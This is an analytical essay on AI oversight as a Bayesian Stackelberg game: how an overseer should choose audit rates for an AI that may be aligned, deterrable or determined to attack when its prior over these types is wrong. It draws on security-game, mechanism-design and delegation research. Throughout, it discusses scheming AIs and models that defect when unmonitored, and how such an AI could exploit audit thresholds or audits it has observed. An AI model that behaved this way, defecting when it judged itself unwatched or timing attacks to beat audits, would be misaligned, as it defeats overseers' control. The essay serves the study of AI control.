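# Monitoring a possibly misaligned AI when the overseer's prior over types is wrong

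## The monitoring game and how its prior can be wrong

Developers of advanced AI systems cannot yet verify what a trained system will do when nobody is checking its work. The system may be aligned, meaning it pursues the goals its developer intended, or it may be scheming, meaning it covertly pursues other goals while appearing aligned. One safeguard is to audit the system's actions and stop harmful ones before they take effect. But audits take time and money, and the overseer must decide how many to run before knowing which type of system it has.

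Game theorists model decisions like this as Bayesian Stackelberg games. A leader commits to a policy, and a follower then responds in the way that best serves its own goals. The leader has only probabilities for what those goals are, and the standard solution is the policy that does best on average under them. If the probabilities are wrong, that policy can be bad, and theorists disagree about how the leader should deal with this. Most of the theory comes from work on security patrols, fraud audits and arms inspection. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026) proposed applying it to AI oversight.

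### The order of play

The overseer, which monitors the AI, moves first by committing to a monitoring policy. The policy is usually randomised, such as "audit each high-stakes action with probability 0.3". The AI can observe or infer the probability but cannot tell which actions the overseer will audit. Chance then determines the AI's type, a hidden disposition that fixes the AI's goals and therefore how it responds to monitoring. Finally, the AI plays its best response, the action that is best for its type under the committed policy.

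The overseer never sees the type before it chooses. It has a type prior, the probabilities it gives to the types in advance. Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types*, write the leader's problem as a weighted average. Let μ(θ) be the probability of type θ, and a(θ, x) that type's best response to policy x. The leader looks for the x that maximises the sum, over all types, of μ(θ) · u(x, a(θ, x)), where u is the leader's own payoff. A policy that solves this problem, together with the responses it provokes, is a Bayesian Stackelberg equilibrium. The prior can come from the leader's beliefs or from watching a population of followers, as Albert, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) note in *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?*

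Training may have fixed an AI system's type before anyone picks an audit rate, so the random draw of a type represents the overseer's ignorance. The "true distribution" can still be understood as the distribution of types among all the systems that similar training runs would produce. A true probability of 1% for some type then means that one in a hundred of those systems would have it.

It is a strong assumption that the AI knows the audit rate. Kim and colleagues discuss it for a similar case, in which people corrupt the feedback data that developers use to train a model. They concede that these people would not see the whole auditing strategy, but argue that attackers can often learn parts of it, such as which samples tend to get a second check. They treat the assumption as conservative because a policy that works against an opponent with partial knowledge should usually work against one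 who knows less.

### An example with three types

Suppose that auditing one high-stakes action costs c = 1 and always stops any attack, while an unaudited attack causes a loss of L = 1,000. The overseer chooses an audit rate x from 0 to 1. These figures are invented, and only their ratio affects when to audit.

The AI has one of three types. The aligned type never attacks. The deterrable type attacks only if x is below 0.5, and the determined type attacks whatever x is. The overseer's expected loss per high-stakes action, for three audit rates, is then:

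| Audit rate x | Aligned | Deterrable | Determined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 500.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The type prior supplies the weights for averaging across each row.

The deterrable type's threshold has an economic rationale, which *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) borrows from Gary Becker's 1968 model of crime. In Becker's model, an offender weighs the gain from an offence against the chance and severity of punishment. In the paper, the AI gets some extra benefit Ω from misbehaving, a reward r_A if it passes and a lower reward r_M if an audit catches it. The AI does better by behaving well once the audit probability exceeds Ω / (r_A − r_M), so a threshold of 0.5 describes an AI whose benefit from misbehaving is half of what it would lose by being caught. The paper does not assume that the AI reasons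 about these payoffs. It uses "incentive" to mean that the training signal makes a behaviour more probable.

Human fraud has the same structure. In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026), a benefits agency commits to audit probabilities, and claimants compare what they could get by lying with what they would get honestly. Suppose a claimant is entitled to 1 but could claim 2 and risk a penalty of 4. If the agency audits a share p of the higher claims, lying yields 2 − 4p on average, so at an audit rate of one quarter the claimant gains nothing on average by lying.

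Some evidence suggests that AI behaviour can depend on oversight in this way. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) describes trained models that defect when a cue indicates that they are unmonitored. Suspicion of a test does not explain the defection, because on a direct probe the models showed more suspicion of being evaluated when monitored than when unmonitored (0.69 against 0.43 in one of three environments). This supports the idea of a deterrable type, but comparing monitored and unmonitored runs cannot locate a threshold between the two conditions.

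### Why commitment helps

Suppose the overseer knows the AI is deterrable. Without commitment, no fixed pair of actions is stable. If the AI behaves, audits are a waste, so the overseer stops them. The AI then attacks, the overseer audits again, and the AI goes back to behaving. Agarwal and colleagues find the same cycle in their model. Under ordinary assumptions about rewards, its only equilibrium is randomised, and training will not generally settle on it.

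In the example's randomised equilibrium, the overseer audits half of all actions and the AI attacks once in a thousand actions. The overseer's expected loss is 1, with 0.5 from audits and 0.5 from attacks that get through. If the overseer instead commits in advance to auditing half of all actions (x = 0.5), the deterrable type does not attack and the loss falls to 0.5, all of it from audits. Commitment helps because it removes the overseer's temptation to skip audits once the AI is behaving.

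This is an instance of a general theorem that von Stengel and Zamir (2010) proved in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*. A leader who can commit does at least as well as in the ordinary equilibria of the same game without commitment. Arms-control theorists have long used the idea, and *Inspection games*, a survey chapter that starts from disarmament problems, treats an inspector who announces a strategy and sticks to it as a natural leader.

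### Two types make a decision problem

Now leave the deterrable type out, so that the AI is either aligned or determined, and let m be the probability that it is determined. The overseer's expected loss is

cx + mL(1 − x), which equals mL + (c − mL)x.

This is linear in x, so the best audit rate is at one end of the range. It is 0 when mL is less than c, because each extra audit then costs more than it saves, and 1 when mL is greater than c. The switch happens at m = c/L, here 0.1%, where every audit rate has the same cost of 1. Raising the prior from 0.09% to 0.11% therefore changes the best policy from auditing nothing to auditing everything.

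Meteorologists know this rule well. *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses* (Stephenson, 2025) derives the same formula for someone who must decide, without a useful forecast, how often to protect against a hazard such as frost. In its example, frost comes on one day in 30, and a day's protection costs a tenth of the damage from one frost. If that damage is 1 unit, never protecting costs 1 unit a month on average and always protecting costs 3, so the user should never protect.

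An error in the prior does little harm close to the threshold, despite the jump there. If m is really 0.11% and the overseer runs no audits, its expected loss is 1.1, compared with 1 under full auditing. The harm is much greater when the prior is on the wrong side of the threshold and far from the truth. Suppose the overseer believes that m is 0.05% when it is really 1%. It expects to lose 0.5 with no audits and 1 with full audits, so it audits nothing. Its actual expected loss is 10 per high-stakes action, compared with 1 under full auditing. The overseer's regret, which is the loss of its policy minus the loss of the best policy for the true distribution, is therefore 9.

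This calculation isn't strategic, because neither type of AI responds to the audit rate. The determined type always attacks and the aligned type never does, so the rate affects how many attacks get through but not how many the AI attempts. The overseer therefore gains nothing here by committing to a rate or by randomising.

### Three types make a game

The deterrable type is the only one of the three that reacts to the audit rate x. We now include it again, with probability d. If x is below 0.5, both misaligned types attack and the expected loss is cx + (m + d)L(1 − x). If x is at least 0.5, the deterrable type stops attacking and the expected loss drops to cx + mL(1 − x). Both expressions are linear in x, so only the rates 0, 0.5 and 1 can be optimal.

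If the overseer still believes that m is 0.05% but also believes that d is 1%, no audits would cost 10.5, half auditing 0.75 and full auditing 1, so it audits half. With m at 0.05%, half auditing is best for any d above 0.025%. Once m passes 0.1%, full auditing is again best whatever d is, because the determined type alone justifies it.

An overseer that audits because it worries about deterrable AIs thus also happens to get some protection against determined ones. If the true m is 1%, an overseer that audits half of all actions loses 5.5 per action, while the overseer in the two-type case, which audited nothing, loses 10. A loss of 5.5 is still well above the 1 per action it would have lost by auditing everything.

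### What can be wrong

A misspecified prior is a type prior that differs from the true distribution, and it can go wrong in two ways.

The overseer may have the right list of types but the wrong weights, as when it puts 0.05% on a determined type whose true share is 1%. Or a type may be missing from the list. Formally, a missing type is a type with weight zero, but the two errors differ in practice. An overseer that has thought of a type can work out what that type would do and check how the answer changes as its weight rises. It can't do this for a type nobody has thought of, which has no column in the table. If only the weights are wrong, full auditing still has a loss of 1, because the loss in that row is 1 for all three listed types. But if an AI spread its sabotage over many small actions that nobody classed as high-stakes, fully auditing the high-stakes actions would add a loss of 1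 and stop none of the sabotage.

Missing types are a real possibility for AI, where the list of types is still disputed. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes three families of motivation that training might favour, and calls them "central but non-exhaustive". One family is schemers, which want influence as a means to some further end. Another is fitness-seekers, which want to do well in training and evaluation for its own sake, or want something close to that, such as reward. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* considers fitness-seekers notably safer than classic schemers in many ways, but still a cause for substantial concern. Whether such an AI would act like the deterrable type, or respond to audits in a way the three-type list doesn't allow for, probably depends on exactly what it counts as success.

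The overseer can also be wrong about how a known type responds, even if every weight is right. For example, the overseer may believe that the deterrable type stops at an audit rate of 0.5 when the true threshold is 0.6. At x = 0.5, the loss against that type is then 500.5 instead of the 0.5 the overseer expected.

Even if the threshold is correct, the deterrable type is indifferent between attacking and behaving at exactly 0.5, and the calculation assumed that it behaves. Stackelberg models usually make this assumption, that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour. *Pure or Unstable* (Bulinski, White and Nguyen, 2026) shows how much this assumption can matter. It fixes the payoffs of a single known follower, draws the leader's payoffs at random from a continuous distribution, and proves that with probability one the leader's best commitment is either a fixed action or a randomised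 policy at which the follower has another, equally good response that would leave the leader worse off. Auditing half the time against a known deterrable AI is a randomised policy of this kind, and the overseer's payoff is 500 lower if the AI attacks than if it behaves.

The overseer can fix this by auditing slightly more than the threshold requires. At x = 0.51 the deterrable type strictly prefers to behave, and the extra audits lower the overseer's payoff by only 0.01 per action. Das and colleagues adopt the pessimistic convention that ties go against the principal, and prove that an exact optimum may then not exist. The example shows why, since any rate above 0.5 deters, but a rate closer to 0.5 always gives the overseer a slightly higher payoff. However, the margin protects only against mistakes smaller than itself, so auditing at 0.51 is no safer than auditing at 0.5 if the real threshold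 is 0.6.

Better estimates of how common each type is would not fix this kind of error. The overseer can include it in the prior by listing several deterrable types, with thresholds such as 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, and giving each a weight. The boundary between the errors therefore depends partly on how finely the overseer divides the types. Much of the literature assumes the responses are known. Bollini and colleagues point out that earlier work on learning in these games assumed that the payoffs of every possible follower type were known, which in a security setting would mean knowing the preferences of every possible attacker.

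### Four positions

A Bayesian Stackelberg model requires an exact distribution over types, which Ananthanarayanan and Kroer (2022), in *Computing the optimal distributionally-robust strategy to commit to*, consider a strong demand on the leader. An overseer that doubts it knows this distribution has four broad options. It can trust the best prior available and play the policy that is best on average under it, relying on bounds that show the loss is small when the prior is nearly right. It can ignore the prior's probabilities and choose the policy with the smallest loss against the most harmful type on the list. It can hedge against a set of priors, called an ambiguity set, by choosing the policy with the smallest expected loss under the worst prior in the set. Or it can learn the distribution, revising both its prior and its policy as evidence about the types comes in.

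## Trust the best available prior

Choosing an audit rate requires weighing the types against each other, because each rate suits only some mixes of types. In the example with three types, m is the probability of the determined type and d that of the deterrable type. Auditing nothing is best when m + 2d is below 0.1%, auditing everything is best when m is above 0.1%, and auditing half is best otherwise. An overseer that declines to state any probabilities and runs no audits therefore makes the same choice as one confident that fewer than one system in a thousand is determined. The Bayesian advice is to state the probabilities openly, improve them as far as possible, and choose the policy that is best on average under them.

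*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) describes a similar link between policies and weights. In its model, a designer decides which patient attributes to reveal to an AI, which then reports how those attributes relate to the need for a treatment. The AI wants either what the designer wants or the exact opposite. More information makes an aligned AI more useful and a misaligned one more harmful, so each choice of attributes has a best-case and a worst-case payoff. The designer can discard any choice that does worse than another on one payoff and no better on the other. Each corner of the remaining set is the best choice for a designer who maximises α times the worst-case payoff plus (1 − α) times the best-case payoff, for some α between 0 and 1. Fudenberg and Liang suggest reading α as the probability that the AI is misaligned.

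The overseer doesn't need exact weights. Any m above 0.1% leads to full auditing, so the overseer doesn't have to decide between 1% and 5%. Precision matters only near the thresholds, and a small mistake there does little harm, as in the two-type case.

### What a small error costs

A short derivation turns this into a guarantee. Let ℓ(x, θ) be the expected loss from policy x against type θ when that type plays its best response. The overall expected loss of x is the average of these losses weighted by the prior, so for a fixed policy it is linear in the prior. Moving one percentage point of probability from one type to another changes the expected loss by one hundredth of the difference between the two types' losses.

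Suppose the overseer believes the prior q while the true distribution is p, and let x_q and x_p be the best policies for each. Write D(θ) for ℓ(x_q, θ) − ℓ(x_p, θ), the extra loss from playing x_q against type θ. The overseer's regret is the average of D under the true distribution, which splits into two sums over the types:

regret = Σ p(θ) D(θ) = Σ (p(θ) − q(θ)) D(θ) + Σ q(θ) D(θ).

The sum weighted by q alone can't be positive, because x_q is the best policy under q. The regret is therefore at most Σ (p(θ) − q(θ)) D(θ).

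We can bound the regret using the total variation distance between p and q, which is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any set of types. With a finite list of types, it is also the amount of probability that has to move between types to turn q into p. Each unit that moves can raise the sum by at most the spread of the loss differences, which is the largest D minus the smallest D. So the regret is at most the total variation distance times this spread.

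In the two-type case, the overseer that believed m was 0.05% when it was 1% had a regret of 9. The total variation distance is 0.95%. Auditing nothing instead of everything lowers the loss by 1 against an aligned AI and raises it by 999 against a determined one, a spread of 1,000. The bound is therefore 0.95% of 1,000, or 9.5.

The remaining 0.5 is the regret of the opposite mistake. An overseer that believed 1% when the truth was 0.05% would incur a loss of 1 from full auditing, when running no audits would have incurred a loss of 0.5. The sum that the derivation dropped is the negative of the regret of believing p when q is true, so Σ (p(θ) − q(θ)) D(θ) always equals the total regret of the two opposite mistakes.

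Similar results hold for mechanisms, which are rules, such as those of an auction, that turn people's reports into outcomes. Makur, Mertzanidis and colleagues (2023) show in *On the Robustness of Mechanism Design under Total Variation Distance* that a mechanism's expected performance changes little when the distribution of types changes little, if the performance measure is bounded. Their proofs pair draws from the two distributions so that the types match as often as possible. The paired types then differ with a probability equal to the total variation distance, and performance can differ only when they do.

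The derivation also requires that each type's response not depend on the prior. This holds for a single AI that considers only its own goals and the audit rate. In an auction, however, honesty may be a bidder's best choice only because of what it expects of the other bidders. A slight change in the distribution of types can then make dishonesty better. Makur and colleagues prove that honesty remains approximately best after such a change if the set of possible types stays the same. The same problem could arise if the overseer used one AI system to watch another and each had to guess the other's type.

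So far the overseer has made only one decision. *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning* (Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues, 2021) studies a learner that makes H decisions in a row and updates its beliefs after each. Its main case is Thompson sampling, an algorithm that draws one possible environment at random from its current beliefs and takes the action that would be best there. If the average rewards of any two actions differ by at most B, starting from a wrong prior instead of the correct one changes the expected total reward by at most 2H²B times the total variation distance between the two priors.

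Simchowitz and colleagues describe this as graceful degradation, but H² grows quickly. The total reward can't vary by more than H times B, and with the example's distance of 0.95% the bound exceeds that limit, and is therefore uninformative, from the 53rd decision on. They also prove that, for the least favourable priors, no bound can improve on theirs by more than a constant factor.

Some Bayesian algorithms are also very sensitive to small errors in the prior. Simchowitz and colleagues give the example of a rule that always takes a particular action if the prior assigns any probability to an environment where that action is best. "Audit everything if a determined AI is possible" would be a rule of this kind, since raising the prior probability of such an AI from zero to any positive number, however small, can trigger full auditing.

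### Rare types and catastrophic losses

A single type can set the spread in the bound, even if that type is rare. In the example, the determined type sets it at 1,000, so an error of 0.1 percentage points allows a regret of 1, which is as much as full auditing costs. The guarantee is therefore useful only if the overseer knows the share of determined AIs more precisely than that. If an attack did damage of 1,000,000, the overseer would have to know the share to within 0.0001 percentage points. If the overseer can't put an upper limit on the damage, there is no bound on the regret.

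So the Bayesian argument is right that losses are proportional to errors in the prior, but the constant of proportionality is roughly the size of the catastrophe. For a rare type, an error that is small in absolute terms can be many times the true probability. If the true probability is 0.05%, an estimate of 1% is off by less than one percentage point but is twenty times too high.

Total variation distance also counts every shift of probability equally, whichever types are involved. Suppose the overseer believes that m is 0.05% and d is 1%. If m is correct but d is really 6%, the distance is 5%, but half auditing is still best, so the regret is zero. If d is correct but m is really 0.15%, the distance is only 0.1%, but the regret is 0.25, because half auditing has a loss of 1.25 and full auditing has a loss of 1.

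The sum Σ (p(θ) − q(θ)) D(θ) is a better guide than the distance alone, because it weights each error by the stakes for that type. The overseer can't evaluate the sum without knowing p, but it can compute it for values of p that it finds plausible and see which ones would make relying on q harmful.

### Too much deterrence or too little

The same error in the prior can be harmless in one direction and expensive in the other. Keep m at its true value of 0.05%, and let the overseer be wrong only about the deterrable type:

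| Believed share of deterrable AIs | True share | Audit rate chosen | Expected loss | Best achievable | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0% | 1% | 0 | 10.5 | 0.75 | 9.75 |

An overseer that plans for deterrable AIs when there are none runs some audits it could have skipped, though these still stop half of the determined type's attacks. An overseer that plans for none when one system in a hundred is deterrable lets through attacks that a 50% audit rate would have deterred. Its regret is 39 times as large as the first overseer's. Yet the total variation distance is 1% and the spread is 1,000 in both rows, so the bound is 10 in both, which equals the sum of the two regrets.

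A Bayesian can answer that expected loss already accounts for this asymmetry. Suppose the overseer thinks d is either 0% or 1% and averages the two into a single prior. Half auditing is then best once it gives the 1% figure more than a 2.5% chance. An overseer that thinks d is probably zero and plans as if it were certainly zero ignores its own uncertainty. The best available prior includes every value the overseer considers possible, weighted by its probability, and can lead to a very different policy from the most likely value alone.

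### Point estimates against broad priors

Experiments on security games have tested how much this matters. By 2010, game-theoretic software was helping to schedule security at Los Angeles International Airport and for the US Federal Air Marshals, using experts' estimates of what terrorists value. *Robust Bayesian Methods for Stackelberg Security Games*, a conference abstract published that year by Kiekintveld, Marecki and Tambe, reported that standard methods, which treat such estimates as exact, gave the defender low payoffs when the estimates were uncertain. Two algorithms that used a distribution over the attacker's payoffs did much better.

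The three researchers published fuller experiments a year later in *Approximation Methods for Infinite Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (2011). In the basic games, a defender has one resource to protect five targets and commits to a probability of covering each. The attacker sees these probabilities and picks the target with the best expected payoff for itself. An attacker's type is what it would gain or lose at each target, so uncertainty about payoffs is a prior over infinitely many types. A defender that replaces each payoff with its average puts its entire prior on one type, the attacker with average payoffs.

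The researchers drew rewards between 6 and 8 and penalties between 2 and 4, then let the attacker's payoffs vary around these values by different amounts. They ran 100 random games at each level of uncertainty, gave every method the same games, and scored each policy against 100,000 simulated attackers. In many cases the defender that used averages did worse than one that covered all targets equally.

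An exact solver that could handle at most seven sampled attacker types did somewhat better. Three approximate methods that used the broad distribution did much better still, and their results were within 0.05 of each other in almost every game. In larger games, with up to 100 targets and 30 games per size, using averages did beat equal coverage, but the methods that used the broad distribution were still clearly better than both.

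Kiekintveld and colleagues gave the methods that used broad distributions the same distribution from which they drew the simulated attackers. An overseer of AI will not have that advantage. The experiments are therefore good evidence that ignoring uncertainty hurts performance, but weaker evidence that a broad prior with the wrong shape would do as well as these methods did. Another method, which did not need to know the distribution's shape, assumed that the attacker might choose any target within some margin of its best one and prepared for the worst of these choices. It matched the three broad methods in the small games, but that result used the best of five margins for each condition, and the researchers saw no obvious way to choose the margin in advance.

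Computation is another obstacle. Kiekintveld, Islam and Kreinovich later switched from distributions to intervals in *Security Games with Interval Uncertainty* because algorithms for Bayesian games did not scale well enough for many applications.

The same lesson applies to the audit example if the overseer is unsure where the deterrable type's threshold lies. Suppose m is 0.05%, d is 1%, and the true thresholds are spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.6. An overseer that uses the average threshold audits at 0.5, so half of the deterrable AIs still attack and the expected loss is 3.25. An overseer that uses the whole spread audits at 0.6, and its expected loss is 0.8. If every threshold were 0.5, auditing at 0.6 instead of 0.5 would raise the expected loss by only 0.05.

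The total variation bound doesn't help here because the distance between a single threshold and a continuous spread of thresholds is 1, its maximum, however narrow the spread. Total variation treats thresholds of 0.5 and 0.501 as entirely different types, although an overseer could deter both with almost the same policy.

### Why the optimum sits on an edge

Point estimates probably gave poor results because, as Bulinski and colleagues proved, the best commitment is with probability one either a fixed action or an unstable randomised policy. In their proof, the leader's payoff is linear in its policy as long as the follower's response stays the same, so the best policy lies at a corner of the region of policies that produce that response. If that corner is a randomised policy, it lies on the border with another region, where the follower responds differently. When the leader's payoffs are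 drawn at random, the two responses are almost never equally good for the leader, which makes the policy unstable. In the audit game, the border is the threshold of 0.5, where the follower switches between attacking and behaving.

The leader's potential loss at such a border is seldom trivial. If its payoffs are uniformly distributed between −W and W, the probability that the best commitment is randomised and the leader's payoffs from the two responses differ by at most Δ is at most of the order of Δ/W. This doesn't imply that large gaps are common, because the best commitment may be a fixed action. When both players' payoffs are random, a best commitment that is a fixed action is stable with probability one.

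Commitment is still useful. Von Stengel and Zamir had already shown that in almost all games the leader can get as close as it likes to its best payoff, even if the follower breaks every tie against it. Das and colleagues go further in their model of benefit fraud by assuming that claimants settle on whichever equilibrium is worst for the agency, and they still find efficient algorithms for computing audit policies.

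However, a policy very close to the edge is safe only if the follower sees it accurately. Muthukumar and Sahai (2019), in *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation*, study a follower that estimates the leader's policy from a limited number of past actions. They prove that in most non-zero-sum games, a randomised Stackelberg commitment fails if the follower is even slightly uncertain about the policy. They address this by moving the commitment slightly into the region where the follower responds as the leader wants, with a smaller shift when the follower has observed more actions.

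Suppose the AI sees whether the overseer audited each of 100 earlier actions and treats the observed share as the audit rate. If the true rate is 0.5, the observed share falls below 0.5 46% of the time, and the deterrable type then attacks. With m at 0.05% and d at 1%, the expected loss is 3.05 instead of 0.75. More observations don't help, because they bring the chance of seeing too few audits closer to 50%. If the true rate is 0.6, the observed share over 100 actions falls below 0.5 about 1.7% of the time, and the expected loss is 0.87.

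The theorem matters to an overseer unsure of its prior because the regret bound covers errors only in the weights on types and assumes each type's losses are known, while the optimal policy tends to be exactly where one of those losses jumps. The theorem itself covers only a single follower with known payoffs. But with several types, expected loss is still linear between thresholds, so the best audit rate is 0, 1 or some type's threshold.

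A broad prior makes the jump in loss smaller. Suppose the overseer believes that every deterrable AI has a threshold of 0.5, and audits at 0.5. If the thresholds are really 0.51, its loss rises from 0.75 to 5.75. Now suppose it believes that thresholds are spread between 0.4 and 0.6, and audits at 0.6. If the thresholds are all really 0.01 higher, its loss rises only from 0.8 to 1.

### Oversight models with a known prior

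*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) criticises classic models of delegation for assuming that the principal, the party that delegates, knows the agent's bias. It considers this assumption unrealistic for AI systems. Several recent models of AI oversight replace the known bias with probabilities over types, but assume that those probabilities are known.

In Fudenberg and Liang's medical model, the designer starts with a probability α that the AI is misaligned. If 30% of patients need the treatment, the designer should reveal enough information for full targeting when α is below one half and nothing when it is above. Full targeting is worth 0.3 per patient if the AI is aligned and −0.3 if it is misaligned, while revealing nothing is worth 0. A designer who believes that α is 0.4 when it should be 0.6 therefore has a regret of 0.06 per patient. This regret is small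 for an error of 20 percentage points because a misaligned AI can do only as much harm here as an aligned one can do good. The stakes are less balanced in the audit example, where the loss from a missed attack is 1,000 times the loss from an audit.

When 40% of patients need the treatment, full trust is best for α below one third. For α between one third and one half, Fudenberg and Liang find it best to reveal only enough information to single out about a fifth of the patients. This intermediate policy is much like half auditing, and it limits both the good and the harm that the AI can do.

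*Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) studies a principal who tests an AI before deciding whether to deploy it. The AI is misaligned with a known probability π. If the principal can commit to a testing policy and keep the AI from telling tests and deployment apart, she can get as close as she likes to her best possible payoff by running enough tests. If she can't commit and the AI remembers its earlier tests, testing is no better than acting on her prior. With a gain of G from good behaviour and a loss of 1 from bad behaviour, she should then deploy the AI if (1 − π)G is greater than π, but a real developer would have to guess π.

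Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, makes the strongest assumption, that both sides know the prior and know that the other knows it. In the main example, a warehouse robot proposes a fast grasp from a high shelf. The grasp is worth 430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is damaged, and the probability of damage is 30%. The robot can tell whether the shelf is damaged, but its human operator cannot. She expects a gain of 49 and would step in only if the probability of damage were above about 34%. The robot finds that the shelf is damaged but expects no correction, so it goes ahead without asking for one.

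Here the prior is correct and a harmful action still gets through, because a policy that is best on average allows some bad outcomes. Tong's remedy is an agreed protocol in which the robot asks for oversight only when it knows of a danger, so the decision to ask no longer depends on the 30%. But this requires the robot and the operator to have the same goal, so it wouldn't work with an AI that wanted the harmful action to succeed.

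A wrong prior would add to the harm. If 40% of such shelves were damaged, an operator who kept trusting the robot would lose 78 per grasp on average, whereas one who stopped it would lose nothing. Tong does not include error in the shared prior among the three open problems it lists, which are the best policy over many rounds, correlated beliefs, and settings where actions change the physical state.

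## Protect against the worst type

The Bayesian guarantee is weakest when a rare type can do great damage, because the overseer then has to know that type's share very precisely. An overseer that doesn't trust its estimates to be that precise can look for a policy whose guarantee depends less on the prior, or not at all. Nguyen, Yadav and colleagues (2014) argue in *Regret-Based Optimization and Preference Elicitation for Stackelberg Security Games with Uncertainty* that in counter-terrorism, a probability distribution over attackers' payoffs can be nearly as hard to assess as the payoffs themselves.

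### Minimising the largest loss

A worst-case-over-types policy is the policy x that minimizes the largest expected loss ℓ(x, θ) across types θ. In the running example, the determined type does at least as much harm as any other type at every audit rate x. The loss against it is x + 1,000(1 − x), which falls as x rises, so the overseer audits everything and has a loss of 1 against every type.

The guarantee holds because the expected loss under any prior is a weighted average of the losses against the individual types, and an average can't exceed its largest term. Suppose the overseer believes that m, the share of determined AIs, is 0.05% when it is really 1%. Under full auditing, the overseer loses 1 per high-stakes action, the same as if its belief had been correct. Mistakes about the deterrable type's threshold do no harm either, because the audits stop any attack that they fail to deter.

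The general theory of games without priors comes from Aghassi and Bertsimas (2006). In their robust games, each player knows only that the payoffs lie in a bounded set. A player judges each strategy by its worst expected payoff over that set, given what the other players do. In equilibrium, every player's strategy is best by this measure. *Insights on the Theory of Robust Games* (2020), which builds on their model, describes it as a conservative way to handle ambiguity without any distribution, and notes that equilibria still exist under standard regularity conditions. Security researchers later applied the same criterion to defenders that commit to a strategy first, as Nguyen and colleagues recount.

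*Insights on the Theory of Robust Games* also measures uncertainty on a scale from 0, where the players know every payoff, to 1, where the set of possible payoffs is at its largest. We can put the audit game on this scale by supposing that the loss from leaving an action unaudited is between 0 and 1,000s, where s is the level of uncertainty. The overseer then minimises x + 1,000s(1 − x), so it audits nothing when s is below 0.001 and everything when s is above 0.001, which is the same policy it would follow at full uncertainty.

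The Bayesian objection that the worst type may be extremely unlikely has little force in the running example. Full auditing has a loss of 1 and no policy has a loss below 0, so its regret is at most 1. To reject full auditing, the overseer also has to be confident that m is below 0.1%.

The objection is much stronger when audits are expensive. Suppose each one costs 400 instead of 1. The loss against the determined type is then 400x + 1,000(1 − x), which still falls as x rises, so the worst-case policy is still to audit everything. The overseer loses 400 per action even if it thinks only one system in a million is determined, although running no audits would then have an expected loss of only 0.001 per action. The policy is the same for every audit cost below 1,000, and the probability of the determined type doesn't affect it because the calculation doesn't use that probability.

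Someone who favours the worst-case policy could reply that a one-in-a-million type doesn't belong on the list. That may be right, but then the overseer is using a probability to decide which types to include.

Ma, McAreavey and colleagues (2018) make a related complaint in *Acceptable Costs of Minimax Regret Equilibrium*. They argue that a defender that uses worst-case methods in security in effect disregards what it knows about the attacker's payoffs, and so accepts a lower expected payoff than necessary. In their example, a surveillance system detects someone loitering near a shopping mall, a currency exchange and a hotel, and only one security team is available. The person may be a terrorist, an armed robber or a pickpocket, and the system estimates a probability for each. A defender that prepared only for the terrorist would ignore those probabilities.

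However, a defender that tries to use information about the attacker may end up with the worst-case policy anyway. Gan, Guo and colleagues (2019) find in *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* that an attacker who responds untruthfully to a learning defender normally leads it to a maximin strategy, the one with the best worst-case payoff.

### Minimising the largest regret

Minimax regret is a less pessimistic rule that also works without a prior. The overseer picks the policy whose largest possible regret is smallest.

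*Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty* (Hyafil and Boutilier, 2012) defines minimax regret for games in which players know only which types their opponents might have. A player's max regret is its largest regret over the types it considers possible, with the other players' strategies held fixed. Hyafil and Boutilier prove that every finite game of this kind has an equilibrium in which each player minimises its max regret, if players can randomise.

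An example from Nguyen and colleagues shows how the two rules can differ. A defender can guard one of three targets at a time and knows only ranges for the attacker's payoffs. Its own payoffs are:

| Target attacked | Defender's payoff if guarded | Defender's payoff if unguarded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6 | −7 |
| 2 | 5 | −6 |
| 3 | 3 | −5 |

The worst-case policy always guards target 1, because guarding it any less could give the defender an expected payoff below −6. But guarding target 1 improves the defender's payoff there by only 1. If the attacker wants target 2, the defender gets −6 when it could have had 5, a regret of 11. The minimax regret policy guards the three targets with probabilities 0.34, 0.44 and 0.22, and its regret is never more than 6.2.

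To apply minimax regret to the audit game, suppose first that the AI is either aligned or determined, and that the overseer knows only that m lies between 0 and an upper limit M. If ML is less than the audit cost c, running no audits is best for every m in that range. If ML is greater than c, the best choice depends on m.

The expected loss is mL + (c − mL)x, and the best achievable loss is mL or c, whichever is smaller. If m is below c/L, the regret is (c − mL)x, which falls as m rises. If m is above c/L, the regret is (mL − c)(1 − x), which rises with m. The largest regret is therefore at one end of the range:

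- At m = 0, the overseer has paid for audits it didn't need, and its regret is cx.
- At m = M, it should have audited everything, and its regret is (ML − c)(1 − x).

Raising x increases the regret at m = 0 and reduces the regret at m = M, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal:

cx = (ML − c)(1 − x), which gives x = 1 − c/(ML).

With M at 1%, ML is 10 and the audit rate is 0.9. The regret never exceeds 0.9 for any m up to 1%. Other limits give these results:

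| Upper limit M | Audit rate | Largest regret | Expected loss if m = M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 1% | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| 10% | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.99 |
| 100% | 0.999 | 0.999 | 1.999 |

Adding the deterrable type changes none of these rates, since every rate in the table is high enough to deter it. Adding it only makes audit rates below one half perform worse, which can't increase the regret of an overseer that audits at one half or more.

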